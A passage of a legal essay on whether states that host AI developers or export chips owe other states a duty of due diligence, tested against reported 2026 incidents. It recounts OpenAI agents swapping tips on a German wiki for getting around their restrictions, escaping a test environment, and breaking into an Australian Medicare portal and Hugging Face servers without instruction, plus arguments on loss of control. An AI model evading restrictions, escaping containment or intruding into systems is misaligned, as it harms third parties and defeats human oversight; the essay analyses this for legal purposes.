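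If all five premises are true, the state is responsible for its own failure. The first two premises are about the law, while the last three depend on the facts and can be tested against the AI break-ins of 2026.

### Whether a general duty exists

The first premise paraphrases the ICJ in the Corfu Channel case. Few lawyers would reject it outright, but lawyers disagree about what kind of rule it is. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings asked whether the climate opinion could support a general obligation not to harm other states' rights and interests. Alternatively, due diligence may be only a standard of conduct that determines how hard a state must try to fulfil some other obligation.

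Whether due diligence is a general obligation or only a standard matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a gang uses a US company's model to hack hospitals in Portugal, and the US government knows and does nothing. Portugal could rely directly on a general obligation if one exists, but if due diligence is only a standard, Portugal must first find another obligation to which it applies. The best-developed one concerns environmental harm, which would not cover these attacks.

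The duty is probably general as the International Court of Justice (ICJ) has worded it, but judges have seldom had to apply it outside a few fields. In the Corfu Channel judgment, the ICJ treated the duty as one of several well-recognised principles and did not confine it to mines or to the sea. But the *Alabama* tribunal applied a standard that the parties had written for it, and both the Pulp Mills case and the seabed opinion relied heavily on treaties. In the Bosnian Genocide case of 2007, the ICJ said that it was not setting out a general law for every duty of prevention.

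It is also hard to decide which acts violate another state's rights. In 2014 hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures in California and leaked the company's documents, and the US government blamed North Korea. Walton's *Duties Owed* found that under the traditional view it was hard to name any rule of international law that such an attack broke. If it is unclear whether a government breaks the law by carrying out such an attack, it is harder to show that another government breaks the law by tolerating one.

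Walton proposes making states liable for serious transboundary harm, which starts in one state and is suffered in another, even when no one has broken a rule. That would help victims, but states have rarely accepted such liability outside special treaties such as the one on space objects. The gap in legal protection may be smaller for hospitals. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* counts healthcare among inherently governmental functions, which international law protects from other states' interference. On that view, an attack on a hospital is easier to classify as a violation than an attack on a film studio.

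The International Law Commission added due diligence to its programme in May 2025 and appointed Ridings to lead the work. Ridings (2024), in a syllabus also called *Due Diligence in International Law*, had named AI development among the newer areas where due diligence is relevant. Her first report, dated March 2026, surveys the history and lists the open questions.

The International Law Commission debated the report between 30 June and 7 July 2026. During the same session, draft rules on piracy and several other topics went to the committee that prepares the Commission's texts, but the Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) records none on due diligence. Ridings, in *International Law Commission*, says the General Assembly will start discussing her report on 26 October 2026. States have also been asked for examples of their practice, which she will use in a second report.

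In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026), Mario Oyarzábal, another member of the Commission, suggests treating the duty not to allow harm to other states as the broad foundation, the duty to prevent significant environmental harm as a more detailed version of it for one field, and due diligence as the test of whether a state has complied. The broad duty would then cover AI, but AI would have no detailed version of its own.

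He also warns that most of the detail in the current law comes from environmental law, which may be a poor model for other fields. He says an earlier study group of the International Law Association, a private body, ended without finding a workable way to compare fields. The Commission's work can also take decades. Its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm came out of a subject it took up in 1978. Governments that want clear duties for AI hosts soon would do better to negotiate them than to wait for the Commission.

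### Whether the duty binds states in cyberspace

The second premise claims that the duty covers private conduct and that it binds states when the harm travels over computer networks. The first claim is well established, since a private yard built the *Alabama* and a private company ran the smelter, but the second is disputed.

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed using computers and networks. This was one of several voluntary norms, so ignoring it does not by itself break the law. UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023) traces the norm to the due diligence principle. It is unclear whether states were restating an existing legal duty in softer language or made the norm voluntary because no such duty existed.

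Governments have given different answers:

- The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice, or the belief among states that they are legally bound, that a general obligation of due diligence would need.
- The United Kingdom said in the same year that, because states call the norm non-binding, there is not enough practice for a specific customary rule in cyberspace. Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, puts Israel and Canada in the same group.
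- France's defence ministry called the duty a customary obligation in 2019. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have also treated it as binding.

Host states disagree about this duty. The United States has by far the most to lose from a binding duty, because of its developers and data centres, but France also hosts a developer and accepts the duty. Canada's position is harder to classify. At the last session of the UN's five-year talks on computer security in 2025, Digital Watch listed it among the delegations disappointed by how little the draft text included on due diligence and other legal questions.

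The case for a binding duty starts from the general rule:

1. The duty in the Corfu Channel case applies to a state's whole territory.
2. Servers, cables and companies are on some state's territory.
3. States have not agreed on an exception for computers.
4. So the duty applies to harm done through them.

A voluntary norm does not create such an exception. States often repeat a legal duty in a political document without cancelling the duty. The UN experts wrote in 2021 that the norms exist alongside international law.

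Opponents reject the first step because, in their view, international custom grows field by field, from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. They argue that a rule about mines in a narrow channel cannot simply be extended to billions of messages a day, most of which no government sees. No international court has held a state responsible for failing to stop private hackers. If governments believed the duty was binding, opponents would expect more of them to demand compensation, given how often foreign criminals attack their hospitals and companies.

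Governments' silence is weaker evidence against a duty than it looks, because they may have other reasons for it. A state that demands compensation for attacks from abroad invites similar demands about attacks from its own territory. But silence is not evidence for a duty either. It is plausible that a binding duty already exists in cyberspace, and this view has growing support, but not all states accept it. Even if the duty becomes customary law, a state that objected clearly and consistently while the rule was forming can argue that it is exempt, and the United States might do so.

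A host state might still have other legal duties even if this general one did not apply. Coco and de Souza Dias's *‘Cyber Due Diligence’* describes the law as a patchwork of protective obligations. Human rights treaties, for example, require states to protect people from private violence as well as from officials. But each obligation covers only some victims or some kinds of harm, and courts disagree about how far human rights duties extend to people abroad.

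Applying the duty to AI requires a further argument. Just Security's article says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight) to be developed and deployed on their territory. The article includes harm from malfunction as well as misuse. "Arguably" seems right, since no court has yet considered either kind of harm.

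### Whether a state has to look

The Corfu Channel rule requires knowledge. If only actual knowledge counted, a government could avoid responsibility by never inspecting its developers. Courts have therefore also considered what a state should have known. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the ICJ held that the duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide.

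Oyarzábal wants the Commission to examine this standard more closely. He traces it to the old idea that a good government keeps watch for risks, and notes that as technology improves, states can fairly be expected to know more. On this view, a government with large intelligence agencies and direct contacts with its AI companies could not claim to know as little as one without them.

Okwori goes further and argues that states must monitor networks and infrastructure, calling this the most important step in preventing harm through cyberspace. She acknowledges that monitoring raises problems of privacy and state capacity, but defers discussing them. Both problems are serious, because a duty to watch all internet traffic would give every government a legal reason for mass surveillance, and poor states could not afford to fulfil it.

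Under the UN experts' 2021 report, as UNIDIR summarises it, a state should take the reasonable steps available to it once it is "aware or has been notified in good faith" of an attack. The experts rejected a broader duty to monitor everything that happens on its networks. This protects a state that could not have known about an attack. It also makes warnings from other states important, because a government that has received a credible one can no longer claim ignorance.

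Supervising frontier developers differs from monitoring the internet because there are few of them, the government knows where they are, and it can ask them for test results without reading anyone's messages. It is more like monitoring a pulp mill, which the ICJ has required, though under a river treaty and for environmental harm. So the experts' refusal to require general monitoring is not an argument against a duty to inspect a few companies.

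Data centres are a harder case, because they have many more customers. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes that states could fulfil their due diligence duties, where these apply, by regulating companies that supply computing power. These companies could identify customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activity and suspend access in some cases. The companies' duties would depend on how serious the risk is and how much they know and control. This would avoid a general search of customers' data, but a state would learn of misuse only if it was a kind of activity that companies had to report or if it left a trace in the records.

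### The limit to physical consequences

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm are the most detailed general statement of what a careful state must do. UNIDIR quotes article 3, which requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm to other states or at least minimise the risk. Other articles require the state to authorise hazardous activities in advance, assess their risks, notify the states that could suffer and consult them about precautions. The articles also cover unlikely disasters, which matters for arguments about AI catastrophes.

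Applied to AI, this list would have a government license the training of a frontier model, have someone test it for dangerous abilities, and tell other governments the results. However, the articles never became a treaty, and article 1 limits them to activities that risk causing harm through their "physical consequences". The Commission added this limit to exclude the effects of economic policy. Without it, a country planning to raise its interest rates might have had to consult every country whose currency would fall as a result.

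How the limit applies to AI depends on the harm. If a gang uses a model to copy and sell a hospital's records, people suffer, but nothing physical crosses the border or is damaged. If the gang instead shuts down the hospital's systems and a patient dies, the harm is physical. That may still not be enough, because the Commission's commentary also requires the consequences to flow from a physical quality of the activity itself.

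In the commentary's example of a weapons store, the articles cover the risk that the store explodes by accident, because that risk comes from the physical properties of what is inside. They do not cover the risk that someone later uses the weapons in a war, because storing weapons does not by its nature lead to their use. On a strict reading, the articles do not fit misuse of an AI model well, because it is more like the use of the weapons. They also fit poorly when a model breaks out of a test and damages foreign computers by itself. That case is more like the explosion, but computer code has no explosive or toxic properties.

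A host state may still have a duty despite this limit, which defines the scope of the 2001 articles. The Corfu Channel rule concerns the rights of other states and contains no such limit. Oyarzábal notes that several states argued in the climate proceedings for a duty of due diligence that is broader than the articles and not confined to the environment. Walton cites a wider definition of transboundary harm that includes some intangible damage and does not require a physical link between cause and effect.

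The limit makes it harder to claim that existing law already requires all of these steps for AI: licensing, assessment, notification and consultation. A host state that accepts a broad duty to take care could still say it never agreed to those particular steps. Other governments could include them in a new agreement, since most of them do not depend on whether the danger is a chemical or a computer program.

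### Why attribution is harder

A victim might prefer to argue that the host state carried out the attack itself. A state commits an internationally wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it, meaning that the law treats the conduct as the state's own, and the conduct breaks one of its obligations. Walton takes these two requirements from another set of articles that the Commission finished in 2001, on state responsibility. Private conduct is normally not attributable. The main exceptions arise when:

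- the law gives a private body governmental powers and the body is using them, as a private prison company might;
- the person acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control;
- the state later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own.

An AI developer that sells a model to the public fits none of these. A government does not make the developer's conduct its own by licensing the company, taxing it or buying its products. Even owning shares in it would not normally be enough. That would change if officials told the company to break into a foreign network.

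Courts have interpreted control narrowly. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. But it did not attribute all their abuses to the United States, because there was no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. A government that only regulates an AI company usually has much less control over what users do with the company's models than the United States had over the contras. When a model does something nobody asked for, it is even harder to find an instruction from the state. Just Security's article therefore concludes that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to states.

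Unlike private activity, the conduct of armed forces is the state's own. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* adds that a state may be responsible even before it uses a military AI system, if it fails to ensure during development or purchase that the system complies with international law. This duty concerns the state's own weapons, so it has little bearing on commercial models.

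A due diligence claim avoids most of the difficulty of attributing private conduct to a state. The victim must show that the government's own officials failed to act, and their conduct is automatically attributable to the state. It does not have to show that the hacker or the company acted for the government. The ICJ considered both kinds of responsibility in the Tehran hostages case of 1980. It held Iran responsible for failing to protect the US embassy when militants seized it in November 1979, although it did not treat the initial seizure as Iran's act. Once Iran's leaders had approved the occupation and decided to continue it, the court treated the occupation as the act of the state.

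The easier route can also lead to a smaller remedy. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the ICJ did not attribute the massacre at Srebrenica to Serbia, but it found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent it. The court refused to order compensation because no one had shown with enough certainty that an attempt by Serbia to stop the massacre would have succeeded. A state whose hospitals suffered an AI-enabled attack could face the same obstacle. Even if it proved that the host should have inspected the developer, it might get no compensation unless it could also show that an inspection would have prevented the attack.

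## Two tests of the duty: the AI break-ins of 2026 and catastrophes that have not happened

Between May and July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT, took over a German website and broke into the computers of an Australian government agency and a US company, though nobody had told them to. Due diligence addresses situations like the German and Australian cases, in which private activity under one state's authority caused trouble in another. The incidents are therefore a good test of how much the duty requires of a host state.

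### What the agents did

The German site, DSEwiki, is for programmers, and anyone can edit it. The agents left about 18,000 messages there, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Khaleej Times, *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026). They swapped answers to test questions and tips for getting around their restrictions. This happened in May, according to ETV Bharat's *Rogue OpenAI Agents Turn German Website Into Message Board For Other Bots* (2026), which relays a Reuters investigation. OpenAI officials knew about it weeks before independent researchers made it public on 4 September. Reuters's sources said that some employees, including legal advisers, had opposed a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one.

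The most detailed account of the Australian case is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, early on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States). An Associated Press report in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, but the tabled documents and later news reports put it in June.

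The agent retrieved public and non-public statistics and read parts of the portal's internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords, or deleted anything. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said that it had since become public. According to a Reuters report in Sowetan, the targets included at least four Australian government sites. The premier of New South Wales said that an OpenAI agent had accessed a database belonging to the state's crime statistics bureau.

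In July, OpenAI agents that were struggling with their tasks looked for shortcuts on the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI software. An independent investigation found that hundreds of agents had been communicating with each other before they escaped their controlled environment. Hugging Face is a US company, so the break-in did not involve one state's activity harming another, but it gave the US government a warning when it became public that month. It also led OpenAI to search its records for other incidents, and the company found the Medicare break-in.

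### How Australia found out, and what it did

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days to tell Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice.

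Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the break-in public on 24 September, after telling Altman that OpenAI had taken far too long. OpenAI apologised and promised a task force in Australia, The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported five days later. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry. He said the company would now notify victims immediately, review its agents' tests back to November 2025 and monitor new models more closely during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A witness from Anthropic told the same inquiry that his company would have reported such a break-in within days.

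On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by several of its agencies. It published the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese promised mandatory incident reporting and a regulator that could test models and impose large penalties. He plans to put the safety rules in a bill in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Officials will also consider a new offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by AI systems.

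These are still plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no new duty, and OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they could choose whether to report a break-in. According to HeadTopics, the Australian police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Whether the break-ins were serious enough

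To prove that the United States broke its duty, a victim would first have to show that the duty covers this kind of conduct. DSEwiki is a private site that anyone can edit. Thousands of unwanted messages are a nuisance to its owners, but it is hard to see how they violated Germany's rights as a state. Australia would have the better claim because the Medicare portal belongs to a government.

The lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem discusses these incidents in *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). She takes two ways of violating a state's sovereignty from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to computer operations: infringing the state's territorial integrity, and interfering with or taking over inherently governmental functions. She assumes for her analysis that states have a duty to respect sovereignty in cyberspace, but notes that lawyers still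 debate whether this duty is part of customary law.

Neither way fits the Medicare break-in well. The agent damaged nothing, which makes an infringement of territory hard to argue. Publishing health statistics is a government activity, but the agent did not stop it; the government closed the portal itself after learning of the flaw. Even if US officials had copied the same statistics on purpose, naming the rule they broke would have been as hard as it was after the Sony Pictures attack.

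Van Benthem also asks whether the rules that protect sovereignty require intent. In her example, a state uses an AI model to defend itself, and the model attacks another state's systems without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. The question also matters when the model belongs to a private company like OpenAI. If a violation of sovereignty requires intent, an accidental break-in is not a violation, and the host state had no violation to prevent.

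Some claims would not require intent, however. Canada was responsible for the damage the Trail smelter did to American crops, even though nobody at the smelter wanted to cause it. If an agent destroyed equipment in a foreign hospital, the victim could invoke the duty to prevent serious harm without showing that anyone meant to attack.

The Medicare case falls far short of that, and Albanese himself reportedly described the break-in as minor. But the consequences were small partly by luck. Marles compared the portal to a field behind a low fence, which the agent climbed without anyone asking it to. An agent with the same task and the same lack of safeguards might have found patient records behind similarly weak security. That possibility is a strong reason for a host state to be more careful in future, but copying health statistics is still not a serious injury.

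### What Washington could have known

By June 2026 the US government had good reason to believe that frontier models could break into computers. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) lists several public warnings. In 2025, groups linked to China used Anthropic's model Claude against foreign governments. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Mythos Preview, to the general public because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, although it struggled against a well-defended network.

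Most of these warnings were about what people might do with a model, but the Medicare agent was doing ordinary research for its own developer. OpenAI says it did not know about the break-in until August. It found the incident by reviewing billions of test and training runs. Without inspectors inside the company, US officials had little chance of noticing one agent among so many.

Australia could reply that the ignorance was itself the failure, because a careful government would have made developers check what their agents did on the internet. The criticism is reasonable, but Australia would have to show that the danger was clear enough in June for a government to demand such checks. The warnings about the models' abilities support its case, but they do not show that officials should have expected an agent to attack a foreign government's website while looking up statistics.

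After the Hugging Face break-in became public, Washington could much more easily foresee that agents might escape a test and attack outsiders, and that the developer might not notice for more than a week. Other developers, including Anthropic and Meta, have reported similar incidents. The obvious question to ask OpenAI was whether its agents had broken into anything else, especially abroad. OpenAI knew by 12 August whether they had broken into Medicare, so a government with the power to demand that information could have had it at about the same time.

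An August warning would still have been useful, because the flaw in the portal stayed open until September and someone else could have exploited it. Albania was likewise responsible in the Corfu Channel case because it failed to warn. If OpenAI told US officials in August, Australia would have a good argument that those officials should have passed the warning on. If OpenAI did not tell them, Australia would have to argue that US officials should have asked.

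### What Washington could have done

OpenAI promised the Australian inquiry that it would notify victims immediately and monitor its training runs more closely. If a company can make these changes within weeks of a scandal, it could probably have made them earlier, and a government could have required it to. Such a rule would not have cost much. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law on reporting break-ins by their agents.

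Developers may not have been able to contain their agents reliably. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that no laboratory has a dependable way to control AI, according to LB.ua's *Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент* (2026). A host state is therefore not in breach every time an agent escapes. But if developers cannot be sure of containing their agents, a careful government has more reason to make them restrict the agents' internet access during tests, or at least monitor what the agents do online.

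The US government might answer that it had no legal power to impose such rules. The export controls it used against Anthropic in June concern who may access a model, so they do not obviously cover what a company's own agent does during a test. Congress may have needed to pass a new law. The *Alabama* tribunal rejected this kind of excuse from Britain, and the excuse is weaker still from a government that does not want the power. Khaleej Times notes that the Trump administration has made opposition to AI regulation a central part of its programme.

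A claim about the June break-in would therefore probably fail, because the harm was slight and US officials had little chance of knowing about it. A claim that Washington should have investigated and warned Australia in August is stronger, but a court might still find the injury too small. The duty has more force for the next incident, because every host government now has reason to expect an escape. If an agent shuts down a foreign hospital, the victim can cite the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents as warnings.

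### Whether anyone has made a claim against the United States

In the news reports on the Medicare break-in, Australia's complaints are all about OpenAI. Albanese objected to how late the company reported the break-in and to the way it did so, and Marles called the situation unacceptable. The reports mention no Australian claim that the US government had failed in a duty, and the reports on DSEwiki mention no such claim by Germany. LB.ua, citing Euronews, says that the European Commission received a report from OpenAI and began an investigation, which also concerns the company.

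Australia has practical reasons to deal with OpenAI directly. The company's local partner wants to build a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney and still needs approval from the state government. Anthropic is waiting for approval of a larger one in Queensland. Australian governments can therefore put pressure on both developers without starting a legal dispute with Washington, which already objects to Australia's rules on social media and news. A small country that no developer wants to invest in might have to rely on the host state, so the duty matters most to countries with the least power to regulate the companies themselves.

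### The argument from precaution

Australia could at least identify a portal, a date and a developer. A government has no such evidence about the disaster that worries many AI researchers most, in which people lose control of an AI system and it causes human extinction. If a state had to wait for an incident before it had a duty, the duty would come too late. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires states to act against this danger. Their argument can be set out as follows:

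1. The chance that AI will cause human extinction is greater than zero.
2. Under a general principle of international law, the precautionary principle, states may not put off action against serious or irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain.
3. The right to life requires states to protect people from grave threats, including threats from private companies and threats to people in other countries.
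4. So states must regulate the development of AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

They divide the danger of extinction into two problems, without claiming that extinction is likely. People might lose control of an AI system more intelligent than they are, for example because it prevents them from switching it off. The system might also be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals that conflict with what people want. People might survive either problem alone, since they could correct a misaligned system they still controlled, and a system beyond their control might behave well. Both together could be fatal, and people might not get a second attempt.

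It is hard to deny that the risk is greater than zero. The article cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. It also cites sceptics, including a forecast that gave transformative AI only a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043, which is still above zero. The break-ins of 2026 make loss of control a little less speculative, because hundreds of agents escaped an environment meant to contain them. But an attack on a software platform is far less serious than a threat to everyone's life.

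### Whether precaution is binding law

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under that version, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states must not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Druzin and colleagues show that treaties on climate change, biodiversity and the sea have adopted similar language. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology also apply the principle to human health. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle was always partly about protecting people, so it should cover a technology that might kill them.

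Courts have been more cautious. The article's own footnotes record several decisions and opinions that point the other way:

- In 1998 the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that the principle still lacked an authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law.
- In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law.
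- In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber saw only "a trend towards" making it part of customary law.
- The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applied only to the environment.

Support has grown since then. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states must apply a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases, without waiting for scientific certainty. But that opinion also concerned the environment, and it interpreted a treaty on the sea. No treaty applies the principle to the risk of extinction from AI. Druzin and colleagues have a reasonable argument for extending it, but they go further than the courts have.

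Even if the principle covers AI, it might only permit states to act. On this weaker reading, which the article takes from the legal scholar James Crawford, precaution justifies regulation when a risk is uncertain. A host state that restricted a dangerous model could defend itself better if another country accused it of breaking a trade agreement, but a state that did nothing would not break any rule. The authors prefer the stronger reading, partly because the Seabed Disputes Chamber treated precaution as part of due diligence. In the chamber's view, a state that ignores "plausible indications of potential risks" is not being diligent.

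The strongest version would reverse the burden of proof, barring a developer from selling a model until it had shown that the model was safe. Druzin and colleagues find this logical because the developer has most of the information. They admit that the idea does not yet have enough international support, and the ICJ refused to reverse the burden in the Pulp Mills case. If no laboratory can reliably control its agents, no developer could prove that a more capable model was safe, so the rule would in effect ban the sale of more capable models.

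The law of the sea supports a more modest duty to share information about risks. In 2001 Ireland tried to stop the United Kingdom from opening the MOX plant, a nuclear fuel factory on the Irish Sea. An international tribunal declined to stop it but held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the risks. For AI, a similar duty would require a host state to tell other governments what it knows about dangerous models, even while scientists disagree about the danger.

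### Whether the right to life protects people abroad

The right to life appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in several regional treaties. It forbids governments to kill people arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from others. Private companies have no direct duties under these treaties, so Druzin and colleagues rely on the state's duty to regulate companies.

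Courts do not require a state to prevent every possible death. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. The risk of extinction from AI would not meet that test today. The paper argues that this test suits threats to individuals, and that courts apply a less strict one to dangerous activities that threaten the public. It cites European cases about a rubbish tip and a reservoir close to people's homes, and a 2019 comment by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant. The committee said that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody has died.

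The reply is right about the danger's imminence but less convincing about its uncertainty. The rubbish tip near Istanbul exploded in 1993, killing 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities about methane. It was well known that methane could explode, whereas experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction at all. The article also cites a case about sea-level rise that would threaten Australian islanders in ten to fifteen years. The committee did not require the danger to be immediate, but it found no violation of the right to life.

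A host state's duties to foreigners are even more doubtful. Druzin and colleagues rely on the Human Rights Committee and on a 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The court said that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the cause is on its territory. Druzin and colleagues say this principle clearly applies to AI, but do not discuss contrary legal authorities.

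Under the Covenant, each state promises rights to people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long read this to mean that it owes nothing under the Covenant to people outside its territory. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that six young people in Portugal were not under the jurisdiction of 32 other countries merely because those countries' greenhouse gas emissions affected them. An AI model's effects may not create jurisdiction over people abroad either.

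The border matters less for extinction, though, because a disaster that killed everyone would also kill the host state's own residents, whom it clearly has to protect. Protecting them would require much the same precautions as protecting foreigners. The border matters more for a disaster that the host could survive and others could not. For example, a rich host might protect its own power grid from AI-enabled attacks while the same attacks caused long blackouts in poorer countries. The argument from the right to life would then be weakest for people in those countries, who would most need the host's help.

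Enforcement would also be difficult. The paper uses human rights law partly because courts and committees can hear complaints under it. But the United States has not accepted individual complaints under the Covenant, and China has signed the Covenant without ratifying it. France and the United Kingdom can be taken to the European Court, but they host far fewer frontier developers. The right to life is also customary law and binds every state, but that does not give victims a court to go to.

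### Whether any small probability would be enough

Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists examined the idea and found no reason to believe it, but few would put the probability at exactly zero. If any chance of extinction obliged states to regulate, they would have had to regulate the collider because of the black hole risk, along with almost anything else someone could imagine ending the world.

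Critics of precaution also argue that regulation can be dangerous, for example if it delays a medical discovery or lets a less careful country take the lead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle could forbid every option, including doing nothing. John McGinnis, another legal scholar, applies this criticism to AI. He thinks that because the benefits are certain and extinction is only a possibility, governments should wait until they know more.

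Druzin and colleagues reply that waiting may be fatal. They compare AI with climate change in the early 1990s, when small island states argued that conclusive proof would arrive only with the disaster. They point out that Sunstein made an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, for which he supported a large margin of safety. International law requires precautions to be cost-effective, but in their view this means that a state must choose the cheapest way to reduce the risk, not that it may do nothing until the expected benefits of regulation exceed the costs.

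This answers McGinnis better than it answers the problem of the collider. The argument would handle the collider better if it dropped the claim that any chance above zero is enough and relied on the seabed chamber's standard of plausible indications. Physicists found no plausible indications of danger from the collider. For AI, many researchers take the danger seriously and can explain how it might arise, and agents have already escaped from tests. A state would then have a duty to act on AI because the evidence of danger is credible.

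A requirement of cost-effectiveness also does not determine how much a state must do. Suppose that inspecting developers would halve the risk, while stopping all training for five years would cut it by 90% at a hundred times the cost. Each could be the cheapest way to achieve its level of reduction, so a government could not use the requirement to choose between them. The article does not settle this either. It cites European cases that require states to license and supervise dangerous activities, but leaves the form of AI regulation for later work.

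The paper comes closest to an answer with its claim that no legitimate aim could justify an AI project that led to extinction. That is true of extinction itself, but not necessarily of every risk of it. People may drive to the shop for milk if they drive carefully, even though buying milk could never justify killing a pedestrian. A host state has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and neither the precautionary principle nor the right to life currently sets a numerical limit.

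The law therefore supports a duty to investigate the risk of catastrophe more strongly than a duty to halt AI development. Assessing the danger and sharing the results would be reasonable under almost any version of due diligence, and a government can do both without first knowing how likely a catastrophe is. If the assessments found strong evidence that a model could escape human control, the host state would have to do more, because the danger would then be foreseeable, not just possible.

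## Whether selling the chips creates a duty for their use

A government that hosts an AI developer can inspect the company, demand new tests or stop a release at any time. A government that exports chips has most of its influence before delivery, when it decides whether to license the sale. After that, the buyer chooses what to run on the chips, and the exporter may never find out. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), a commentary on US policy, argues that US companies have no control over what customers do with chips after the sale.

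An exporter keeps some influence after the sale, because a buyer that wants spare parts or next year's chips has a reason to keep its promises. But the exporter can use this influence only if it learns that the buyer has broken a promise. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations reported that existing chips had no mechanism for confirming their location or switching them off remotely. An exporter therefore has to consider misuse before the sale, when it knows least about how the chips will be used.

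Governments have faced the same problem with nuclear goods and with weapons. International law also has a general rule against helping another state break it.

### Nuclear supplies

A state that buys a reactor to make electricity could use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Article III.2 of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty addresses this danger. The text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the nuclear material involved will be under safeguards. Safeguards are the measurements, records and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons.

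The seller has to make sure that inspectors will be able to check for cheating, not predict whether the buyer will cheat. This is a sensible rule for equipment that lasts for decades, since nobody can know who will govern the buyer's country in thirty years.

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which showed that a country could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries began meeting the next year and founded what is now the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 48 member governments. Its guidelines are not legally binding, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) explains in an account of its own work, but members commit to applying them through their national laws. For goods made specifically for nuclear use, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2016) set these main terms:

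- The buyer's government must formally promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosive.
- A buyer without nuclear weapons must normally have placed all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, including material from other sellers.
- The two governments must agree on how well the buyer will protect the goods against theft.
- Anyone who later receives the goods must make the same promises, and so must anyone who receives similar goods made with their help. For the most sensitive items, the original seller must also consent.
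- Even if the buyer accepts all this, the seller should refuse unless it is satisfied that the sale will not contribute to nuclear weapons or nuclear terrorism.

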